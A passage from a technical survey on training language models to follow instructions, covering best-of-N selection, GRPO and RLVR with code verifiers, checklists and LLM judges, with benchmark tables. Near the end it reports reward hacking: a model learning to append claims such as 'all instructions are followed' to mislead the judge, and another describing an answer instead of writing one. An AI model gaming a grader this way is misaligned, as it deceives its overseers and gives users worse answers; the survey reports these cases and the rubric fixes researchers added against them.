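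A weighted sum depends on the scale of its parts. In the photosynthesis example, C passes all three checks and gets 1.9 + 1 = 2.9, while B passes two and gets 2.6 + 0.67 = 3.27. The sum therefore picks B, which is over the word limit. With a weight above 2.1 on the checks, it would pick C. If the constraints are strict, filtering is safer because a high judge score can't make up for a violation. If a small violation is tolerable, or if the generated checks are often wrong, the sum has an advantage because one failed check doesn't eliminate a good answer.

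A check cannot affect the choice if every candidate gets the same result, as when all eight answers avoid commas. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts by checking claims on which the leading candidates disagree. In an ideal case, where 64 candidates cover every combination of answers to six yes-or-no questions, six checks identify the right candidate, whereas testing candidates one at a time could take up to 63. On questions about medical images, the method did not always help, but it did when the checks were reliable and separated candidates still in contention.

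Word counts and keyword searches take so little compute that a selector can run them on every sample. Limiting checks is more useful for soft constraints, where each check requires a call to a judge. For example, a selector can run all the word counts and keyword searches first, then have a judge assess tone only if the remaining answers seem to differ in tone.

### How far selection can change the answers

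A serious flaw in a selector does less damage than it would in training, because best-of-N selection can only choose among the N samples the model has written. Selection can therefore make an answer at most N times as likely as before. If one in 10,000 samples is a worthless answer that the judge scores highly, users will see such an answer at most eight times in 10,000 with N = 8.

There is also a limit on the average change. Rank all of a model's possible answers by the selector's score, and let u be the share of them that rank below a given answer. For ordinary samples, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N samples falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). The usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the returned answers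 have become. Here it is

KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 8 this comes to about 1.2 nats (natural-log units), so the returned answers are, on a geometric average, about 3.3 times as likely as under ordinary sampling. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Ties reduce the change, so in general the formula gives an upper limit.

Selecting with a verifier and breaking ties at random changes the distribution even less. If half of a model's answers pass, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. "Sunlight sunlight" is as rare among the chosen answers as among all the answers that pass.

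Training has no such built-in limit, because each update changes the distribution from which the model draws its next samples, so the increases multiply. If a developer repeatedly trained a model to imitate its own best-of-8 choices, an answer could in principle become eight times as likely after one round, 64 times after two, and about a billion times after ten, up to a probability of 1. A flaw that appears in eight of 10,000 answers under selection could therefore become the model's standard answer under repeated training. Selection is also easier to undo, because it leaves the model unchanged and the developer can simply replace the judge.

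The protection weakens as N grows. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the judge's top score. Suppose also that the other answers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the judge ranks them perfectly. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then 0.999^N × N/(N + 1).

| N | Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Chance that a worthless answer wins | Expected quality of the choice |
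|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.8% | 0.88 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 3.2% | 0.94 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 22.6% | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63.2% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks at about N = 31 and then falls, while the judge's score for the selected answer keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, where selecting more strongly on an imperfect score eventually makes the real result worse. It can happen even with an accurate judge, since this one is right about 999 answers in 1,000.

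The decline at large N comes from rare answers that the judge badly overrates. If the judge's errors are random, moderate in size and unrelated to quality, a larger N brings diminishing returns but no decline. A verifier filter removes overrated answers that break a hard constraint, such as an engaging but overlong 300-word explanation of photosynthesis. It does not remove a false explanation that is short, fluent and comma-free.

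Zhang and colleagues found steady gains up to N = 40, which is reassuring for the sample counts that are practical for most systems. Their results don't show where a decline would begin, which depends on how often a given model writes answers that a given judge overrates. Developers can look for that point by selecting answers at several values of N and having people or a different judge rate them. They can't use the selecting judge's scores for this, because those rise with N whether or not the answers improve.

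## Training a model on verifier rewards

The verifiers that select an answer can also supply the reward for training, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on maths problems.

### One GRPO update, step by step

GRPO's predecessor, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. The second model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory. GRPO removes the second model and instead compares each answer's reward with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt.

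Suppose a model answers the photosynthesis prompt eight times and two of the answers pass all three verifiers. Each of those two earns a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the spread, measured as a standard deviation, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage A:

A = (r − mean) / spread

The passing answers get (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and the failing ones get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The exact values depend on how the program computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.

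Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If an answer fails because of one comma, the update discourages the comma and the good words around it equally. Training can still eventually discourage the comma specifically, because the good words also appear in answers that pass.

The update then changes the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers:

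min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

Here ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability from 10% to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further does not, so one lucky group cannot change the model much.

The KL term keeps the model close to a frozen copy made before training. If the current model gives a token probability p and the frozen copy gives it q, the penalty is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and 1.40 when the token has become ten times as likely. The reference point for clipping resets with each batch of answers, whereas the KL penalty grows as the model drifts from the frozen copy.

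The gain from training on verifier rewards depends heavily on the weight β. When Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on these rewards, its IFBench score rose by 19.2 points with β at 0.001 but by only 0.8 points with β at 0.05.

If none of the eight answers passes, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The spread is also 0, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing from the group, even if some answers nearly passed. The same is true when all eight pass, though the model then has less left to learn. A model that passes a prompt 2% of the time gets no signal from 85% of its groups of eight, or from most groups of 16.

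### Partial credit

Many recipes therefore set an answer's reward to the share of constraints it satisfies. With the three hard constraints in the photosynthesis prompt, the advantages change as follows.

| Constraints that the eight answers meet | Reward only for meeting all three | Reward for the share met |
|---|---|---|
| Two meet 3, four meet 2, two meet 1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.41, 0, −1.41 |
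| Five meet 2, three meet 1 | all 0 | +0.77, −1.29 |
| All meet 2 | all 0 | all 0 |

In the second row, partial credit produces a training signal from a group that would otherwise provide none. It does so by encouraging five answers that all break a constraint. This can help the model progress towards full compliance, but it could also teach the model to satisfy only the easy constraints. In the last row, partial credit doesn't help because every answer earns the same amount.

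Dividing by the spread causes a different problem when rewards are nearly equal. Suppose a prompt has six constraints, seven answers meet them all, and the eighth misses one. The eighth answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had missed all six. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) calls this low-variance amplification. It also points out that the advantages don't reflect the group's average reward. A group in which five answers meet two constraints and three meet one gets the same advantages as a group in which five meet three and three meet two.

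A simple remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division, as the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does for an open 16-billion-parameter model. The answer that missed one of six constraints would then get −0.15, and one that missed all six would get −0.88.

### Tülu 3

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR and applied the method to maths and to constraints from IFEval. RLVR was the last of three training stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the model to imitate example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. RLVR then used about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check.

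This stage used PPO rather than GRPO. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned 0, with a penalty of 10 if the answer reached the length limit unfinished. The effect on instruction following was small. The 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 82.4, and the 70-billion-parameter model's rose from 82.6 to 83.2. Some runs of the smaller model reached 84.8 but tended to produce models that were worse at other tasks.

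### The IF-RLVR recipe

In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues got much larger gains with IF-RLVR, a recipe that concentrates on constraints. They randomly sampled requests from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and appended constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. The reward is the sum of the credit for each satisfied constraint, with optional weights. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1. Training for 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

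| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

The IFBench gains are more impressive than the IFEval gains because none of IFBench's 58 constraints appeared in training. However, IFBench tests the same skills as IFTrain, which Pyatkin and colleagues designed to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting. Tülu 3's score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on IFBench's word-level constraints, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on its counting constraints.

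After IF-RLVR, models that started from base models scored higher on IFBench than those that started from instruction-tuned ones. But they also had a template that prompted them to reason before answering, a response limit five times as long, and no KL penalty, so their lack of instruction tuning may explain little of the difference. They were also poor assistants. The model that started from Qwen2.5-7B base scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K, compared with 21.3 and 83.2 for the trained Tülu model.

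Yoon and colleagues repeated the recipe in 2026 with the released training set of 95,373 prompts. Across Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning, the average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9. The constraint gains seem easy to reproduce, but answer quality fell in every case.

### What made the recipe work

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. One plausible reason is that more constraints allow more levels of partial credit, so fewer groups of responses have equal rewards. The model also sees each type of constraint more often when prompts contain more of them.

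The range of numbers in the constraints, such as the 12 in an IFEval prompt that allows "at most 12 sentences", also mattered. In one experiment, training on limits from 20 to 40 and testing on limits from 1 to 20 gave consistently worse results than training on the test range. This suggests that the model partly learns particular lengths instead of learning to count. Training on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as training on the test range, and often better.

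Adding IFEval's own templates to IFTrain helped IFEval scores more than IFBench scores. When Pyatkin and colleagues removed one category of constraint at a time, leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores most. Leaving out capitalisation or formatting constraints made little difference, perhaps because Tülu 3 already scored 82.9 and 94.2 on those before training.

In some IFBench tests, the model must rewrite its previous answer to meet a new constraint. When Pyatkin and colleagues added conversations of this kind to the training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its score on single-message IFBench prompts rose from 45.9 to 54.8, but its IFEval score fell by 2.5 points. Training on these conversations alone lowered the single-message score to 34.7.

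### The same verifiers in DPO and GRPO

Verifiers can label data for other training methods, so some of IF-RLVR's success might come from good labels rather than reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this by training Tülu 3 8B with DPO and with GRPO, using the same prompts and verifiers.

| Benchmark | Starting checkpoint | Before | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | SFT | 72.8 | 76.89 | 85.77 |
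| IFEval | DPO | 81.1 | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| IFBench | SFT | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| IFBench | DPO | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

(The "before" scores come from a separate comparison and may use a more lenient measure.)

Starting from the DPO checkpoint, GRPO finished ten points ahead on IFEval, or about 54 of the 541 prompts. Its lead on IFBench was 1.3 points, or about four of the 300 prompts, which could easily be chance. On this evidence, GRPO's advantage is well established for the kinds of constraint used in training but doubtful for new ones.

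Preference pairs were hard to build. For each prompt, Pyatkin and colleagues needed one answer that satisfied every constraint and another that broke at least one constraint. They collected answers from five models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The best model satisfied every constraint on 26% of the prompts and the worst on 6%. The models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones. Of the prompts they got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five. They ended up with 31,751 usable prompts.

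Pyatkin and colleagues see this as an argument for RLVR, because it can draw a signal from hard prompts as well as easy ones. It can do so if the reward gives partial credit, since an answer that meets four of five constraints then earns more than one that meets three. But a developer could also build preference pairs by favoring the answer that meets more constraints, so part of the difficulty comes from requiring a perfect answer in every pair.

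Both methods trained on the same prompts, so harder prompts cannot explain GRPO's lead in this comparison. A more likely reason is that GRPO learned from the model's own current answers, including its mistakes, while DPO learned from a fixed set of answers that other models had written. The shortage of hard prompts may help explain why GRPO reached only 30.6 on IFBench here, compared with 44.6 in the main experiment.

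### Fine-tuning on verified answers

An alternative that takes less compute is to fine-tune the model on only the answers that pass. It differs from GRPO mainly in how much each prompt counts. Suppose one of eight answers passes on a hard prompt and seven of eight pass on an easy one. Fine-tuning on every passing answer gives the easy prompt seven times as many examples. Under GRPO, the passing answer to the hard prompt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each passing answer to the easy prompt gets +0.38, so the passing answers to each prompt have the same total advantage. GRPO also makes failing answers less likely, whereas fine-tuning ignores them.

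Zeng and colleagues used the same checks for both methods in *VISA*, their system for instructions about images. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 15,000 examples and tested it on MM-IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions.

| Training | Constraints on the answer | Understanding the image | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuning on verified answers | 67.2 | 54.0 | 63.9 |
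| Reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 59.0 | 64.9 |

Reinforcement learning scored one point higher than fine-tuning overall, entirely because it answered five more of the 100 questions about image content correctly. The two methods were level on the 300 prompts that test constraints. Fine-tuning had one advantage, since a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, generated its example answers. Some of the checks were LLM judges, so the comparison is only a loose test of verifier rewards.

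### Hard prompts and wasted samples

Much of the work since IF-RLVR aims to help models learn more from prompts on which they nearly always fail. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints each. They tested the models on IFEval and on 500 new prompts similar to the training prompts.

Ordinary GRPO helped both models, but less on the new prompts than on IFEval. For Gemma, the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied rose from 45.1% to 62.4% on IFEval and from 18.8% to 29.0% on the new set. For Llama, it rose from 46.8% to 58.5% on IFEval and from 20.8% to 24.8% on the new set. Success fell steeply as prompts had more constraints, and with five constraints it was only about 12% after GRPO.

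One of their changes adds a fixed standard to the advantage, so that equal rewards no longer cancel out. For a prompt with C constraints, an answer that meets a share r of them also gets

δ = 2√C (r − 0.5)

With three constraints, this is −1.73 for an answer that meets none and +1.73 for one that meets all. At their usual mixing weight of 0.2, eight complete failures would each get an advantage of −0.35 instead of 0. The update then discourages everything the model wrote, but it still contains no example of a passing answer. With this change, Gemma's success rate on the new prompts rose from 29.0% to 32.6%, while Llama's went from 24.8% to 24.9%. A gain in one of two models, on 500 prompts, is weak support for the method.

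They also sampled each group at several temperatures, such as 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, to make its answers differ more. With groups of four, this raised Gemma's success rate on the new prompts from 28.6% to 30.6%, slightly above ordinary GRPO with groups of eight. If the result holds up, varying the temperature could halve the number of answers needed, and generating answers takes a large share of the compute used in training.

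*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) selects some of the model's failed answers, rewrites their instructions, and scores each answer against its new instruction. For example, if a prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis with no commas and at most 100 words, a 103-word answer with no commas fails, but it passes if the rewritten prompt drops the word limit. The model can then learn from the constraints it met. It learns less about the constraint it failed, so the method still depends on ordinary samples to teach that one.

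The Instella-MoE developers discarded groups of answers that all received the same reward and kept sampling new prompts until the batch was full. This gives every update a useful comparison, but generating the discarded answers still uses compute, and the model never learns from a prompt on which it always fails.

### Transfer to constraints that no program checks

Users also ask for a warm tone or for writing suited to a particular audience, and verifiers cannot reward either. Training on hard constraints might still help with such requests if it taught the model to attend to instructions in general, but the 2026 results show little sign of this.

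Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues also tested the models on FollowBench, which covers style and situation as well as format and uses both rules and LLM judges. After ordinary GRPO, Gemma's strict success rate rose from 52.9% to 53.2% and Llama's fell from 59.8% to 58.9%, although both had gained more than 11 points on IFEval. With two of the proposed changes combined, Gemma reached 59.7%, but Llama stayed below its starting score.

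Yoon and colleagues ran a broader test with FollowBench and two other benchmarks, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which score answers against lists of criteria. Across five model settings and nine measures, IF-RLVR improved on the starting model in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Four of those improvements were on ComplexBench's format score, the measure closest to the training constraints. ComplexBench's semantic score fell in all five settings, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

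Models that reasoned before answering improved in 9 of 18 comparisons, compared with 5 of 27 for models that answered directly. Six of the nine improvements came from Qwen3-4B with reasoning, including one on AdvancedIF, where the share of prompts on which it met every criterion rose from 41.1% to 44.6%. Transfer is therefore possible but unreliable. Many of these criteria concern the content of the answer, so the loss of answer quality after IF-RLVR probably hides some improvement in following soft constraints.

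### Verifier rewards in released models

Developers of released models usually combine constraint prompts with other training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of fully open models from Ai2, trained with SFT, DPO and then RLVR using an extended version of GRPO. The RLVR stage covered maths, code, instruction following and general chat. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT, as Pyatkin and colleagues also found for Tülu 3.

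The Instella-MoE report includes scores for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reasoning model after each stage.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.9 | 77.3 | 90.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 46.7 | 45.2 | 51.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.0 | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| MATH | 94.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 |

DPO lowered the model's IFEval score by almost five points, and RLVR then raised it by more than that. AlpacaEval scores also rose, whereas they fell from 33.5 to 21.3 when Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on constraints alone. The mixture of tasks may explain the difference, but the models and much else also differ between the two cases.

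*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has a separate stage for instruction following after the one for coding. This stage uses 14,000 prompts with constraints that Python can check, and longer conversations in which the model has to keep following earlier instructions. It raised five of the six reported scores by 3 to 25 points and lowered the sixth by about one.

Less is known about the larger models. Yoon and colleagues say that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 were trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following, and cite both as examples of models that satisfy constraints at a high rate but give comparatively poor answers.

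Training on constraints can damage a model's other skills. Instella-MoE's developers trained a copy of the model on constraints alone for 1,400 steps, or about 717,000 answers. The copy became an expert at following instructions but got worse at maths and reasoning, so they used it as a teacher instead of releasing it.

The student, a fresh copy of the DPO model, answered a mixture of prompts, half of them with constraints. The training signal for each token was the difference between a teacher's and the student's log-probabilities. The teacher was the constraint expert on prompts with constraints and the original DPO model on all others. Because the student started as a copy of the DPO model, training on those other prompts mostly kept it from changing. The student gained most of the expert's skill at following instructions and stayed about as good as the DPO model at maths and code.

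## Training on judge rewards and on mixtures of rules and judges

Judges can score qualities that verifiers can't measure, such as a warm tone, so developers also train on judges' scores, alone or alongside verifiers. Training needs one number for each answer, and there are several ways to get it from a judge.

### From verdicts to one number

The simplest way to get a reward from a judge is to ask it for an overall score. Another is to give it a list of criteria, called a rubric or checklist, and combine its verdicts on the items. A third way, which *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes as a baseline, is to compare the answers in a GRPO group in pairs and reward each answer with its win rate. Pairwise comparison suits GRPO, which only uses an answer's standing within its group, but it takes many judge calls, since a group of 16 answers has 120 pairs.

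Rubric rewards are usually a weighted average. *RAR^2* (2026) gives a standard form, in which c_i is the answer's score on criterion i and w_i is the criterion's weight:

reward = Σ w_i c_i / Σ max(w_i, 0)

A criterion with a negative weight is a penalty and doesn't count toward the denominator. Suppose a rubric for the photosynthesis prompt gives 3 points for explaining how plants make food, 2 for suiting a ten-year-old and 1 for a warm tone, and subtracts 1 for a factual error. An accurate, warm explanation that is too difficult for a child earns 4/6, and so does a simple explanation that lacks warmth and contains an error.

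In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of tie. They also point out that fixed weights express how much a criterion should count, not how well it separates the current answers. They instead use a model from educational testing that treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. Their method averaged 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO across four test sets, mostly medical and scientific.

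### Checklists as rewards

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which tests whether scoring items separately is worth the effort. It used checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. A large model wrote each checklist by looking at answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail, with a weight for each item. This worked better than extracting checklists from the instructions alone, since training on those lowered the model's strict IFEval score by three points.

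A judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then scored two answers to each instruction from 0 to 100 on every item. It gave each answer 25 scores per item, which RLCF averaged. If a program could check the item, RLCF averaged the program's verdict, 0 or 100, with the judge's average score. RLCF preferred the answer with the higher weighted average over all items and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

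The table compares RLCF with DPO on pairs labelled in two other ways, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Source of the labels | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 33.5 |
| Judge, one overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

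The same judge model produced the labels in the second and fourth rows. Training on its overall scores made the model worse on all four benchmarks, while training on its checklist scores improved results on three and did not lower the fourth. The programs explain only part of this difference, because a checklist without them still reached 73.8 on FollowBench. Training on the reward model's scores worked far better for AlpacaEval, which measures general preference, but lowered results on IFEval and FollowBench.

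Averaging the program's score with the judge's is questionable for hard constraints. If an answer has 103 words and the limit is 100, the program gives it 0, but a judge that miscounts might give it 90, so the item scores 45. Averaging does give some protection against faulty programs, and RLCF tested its programs less thoroughly than AutoIF does. When training started from a base model, leaving the programs out gave better results, scoring 55.3 on FollowBench compared with 51.7 when they were included.

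### VerIF

Peng and colleagues divided the work more cleanly in VerIF, the training method that accompanies the VerInstruct dataset. Code checks the hard constraints and returns 1 if the answer meets all of them. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, reads all the soft constraints at once and returns 1 if the answer meets all of those. The reward is the average:

reward = (code + judge) / 2

An answer can therefore earn 0, 0.5 or 1. A warm, clear explanation of photosynthesis that is three words over the word limit gets 0.5, and so does a curt one within it.

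Peng and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on VerInstruct, which has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. They sampled 16 answers per prompt. The table shows the model that started from Tülu 3 SFT alongside the finished Tülu 3, which was trained with DPO on about 271,000 pairs and then with RLVR.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 SFT | With VerIF | Finished Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
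| IFEval, strict | 68.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 40.3 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| SysBench | 33.2 | 54.7 | 48.9 |
| FollowBench | 62.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| CFBench | 32.0 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.9 | 22.0 | 39.9 |
| GSM8K | 78.8 | 83.4 | 88.4 |

VerIF improved every score, including those for long conversations (Multi-IF) and system prompts (SysBench), although VerInstruct contains neither. It beat the finished Tülu 3 on three of the seven benchmarks and came close on two more.

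The AlpacaEval 2 results don't establish that adding a judge for soft constraints protects general quality. VerIF raised one model's score, while IF-RLVR lowered Tülu 3's from 33.5 to 21.3, but these two models started with very different scores and finished within a point of each other. The score of the other model trained with VerIF, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

### Accuracy and coverage

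Peng and colleagues also trained Tülu 3 SFT with parts of the reward removed or replaced.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 42.0 |
| QwQ-32B for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 38.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 39.0 |
| Code for hard only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 32.0 |

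Code alone did worst on every benchmark. About 78% of the constraints in VerInstruct are soft, so the code-only reward left out nearly five of the six constraints in a typical instruction. The results in the last row therefore reflect how few constraints code covered as much as how accurately it checked them, and they give little idea of how code would do on a dataset like IFTrain, where every constraint is hard.

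The first two rows are a fairer test, because both rewards cover every constraint and differ mainly in whether code or a judge checks the hard constraints. Using code raised scores by 2.8 points on both IFEval (about 15 of 541 prompts) and Multi-IF, a smaller advantage than the judge's trouble with counting would suggest. Peng and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its IFEval score, which tends to inflate all the IFEval figures.

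The choice of judge mattered more. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason before answering, lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, even though code still checked the hard constraints. Peng and colleagues suggest that judging several soft constraints in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning.

Rewarding only soft constraints raised the IFEval score by almost eight points, even though IFEval has no soft constraints. Attention to instructions may carry over from one kind of constraint to the other. Another possible explanation is that the soft constraints included some hard ones. The paper's main text lists format as a hard constraint, but the appendix counts it as soft to reach the 78% figure. If the judge rewarded some format constraints, the model was trained directly on part of what IFEval tests.

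The training reward rose fastest when the judge checked everything and slowest when code alone did. Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge may be easier to fit or exploit than code. The reward curves can't confirm this because each reward is measured on its own scale, but the fastest-rising reward did not produce the best model.

### What a judge costs

Judging answers took roughly 80% of each training step in VerIF. Each batch had 32 prompts with 16 answers each, and the judge, QwQ-32B running on eight H800 GPUs, needed about 180 seconds to evaluate all 512 answers. The whole project used about 1,900 GPU hours.

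Peng and colleagues therefore trained a smaller judge. They collected about 130,000 answers from six models, had QwQ-32B write a step-by-step verdict on each, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. The small judge runs on one GPU and takes 120 seconds per batch, so it uses about a twelfth of the larger judge's GPU time.

| Judge for soft constraints | IFEval | SysBench | FollowBench |
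|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.7 | 68.6 |
| Small judge, fine-tuned | 80.0 | 49.5 | 68.8 |
| Same small model, not fine-tuned | 77.1 | 42.7 | 62.0 |

The paper calls the small judge's results comparable to QwQ-32B's. That is accurate for FollowBench but generous for the other two benchmarks, where the gap is about five points. Fine-tuning on QwQ-32B's verdicts was still clearly worthwhile.

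Scoring answers for RLCF was similarly compute-intensive. It took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs with 25 scores per item, and 40 hours with five. Using five scores worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### AdvancedIF and RIFL

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from Meta with 1,645 conversations. Human experts wrote the criteria, whereas VerIF and RLCF had relied on language models. The benchmark covers single messages with at least six instructions, long conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and system prompts. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed. Each conversation has between six and ten criteria on average, depending on the category, and an answer counts as correct only if o3-mini judges that it meets all of them.

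GPT-5 had the best score in the paper, 77.9%. Mercor's *The AdvancedIF leaderboard* has since listed a top score of 86.7%.

The accompanying training method, RIFL, uses Llama 4 Maverick for all three of its parts. It first trains a rubric generator to write criteria, using several thousand expert examples. This raised the generator's agreement with experts' criteria on new prompts from an F1 of 0.639 to 0.790. RIFL then trains a judge to apply the criteria, first by imitating human evaluations and then through reinforcement learning that rewards matching the experts' verdicts. The judge's F1 rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. Finally, RIFL trains the model itself on the judge's verdicts.

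| Benchmark | Before | After RIFL |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single messages | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, long conversations | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The gains are solid on AdvancedIF and smaller on other benchmarks. This may be partly because one company, Surge, supplied experts for both the training prompts and AdvancedIF.

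In early runs by He and colleagues, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving higher scores. They then added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer be free of odd artifacts such as lengthy self-evaluation and that its last sentence be complete. In RLCF, the model sometimes described an answer instead of writing one, so RLCF also added an item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly.

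He and colleagues report that the two criteria fixed the problem and that the trained judge was harder to mislead than the original. They support both claims with sample answers rather than measured rates. In one sample, a model trained without the extra criteria wrote five jokes for a kindergarten class, then added notes on how each one met the requirements.

A smaller experiment suggests that judge rewards can work with very little data. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 of AdvancedIF's single-message prompts. The model's average score on the criteria rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. On IFEval, its scores for eight of nine constraint types stayed level or improved, by at most 4.5 points.

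### All-or-nothing and averaged rewards

RIFL gives a reward of 1 only if the answer meets every criterion. In experiments by He and colleagues, this reward led to an average AdvancedIF score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met. They also tried an equal mixture of the two rewards, but its reported average of 55.7 doesn't match its three category scores, which average 52.8.

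They give two possible reasons for the result. The strict reward matches how the benchmark scores answers, and the share of criteria met may pick up more of the judge's errors.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) made the same comparison on three models, using code to check hard constraints and DeepSeek-V3 to judge soft ones. All scores below are the percentage of prompts whose answers met every constraint.

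| Model | IFEval, averaged | IFEval, all-or-nothing | IFBench, averaged | IFBench, all-or-nothing | AdvancedIF, averaged | AdvancedIF, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.3 | 83.0 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 | 79.7 | 28.2 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.2 | 76.2 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 36.3 | 35.3 |

The all-or-nothing reward did better than the averaged reward in seven of nine comparisons, mostly by small margins. It also did better in six of nine when the measure was the share of constraints met, which is what the averaged reward is based on. Its advantage therefore can't be due only to the match between reward and benchmark.

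The largest gap, for Llama on IFEval, reflects a training failure. With the averaged reward, the model's accuracy on its training prompts dropped sharply partway through training, and it finished below its starting score of 70.6. *Rubrics to Tokens* attributes the failure to the reward's ambiguity, since two answers that meet different halves of a list of requirements earn the same reward.

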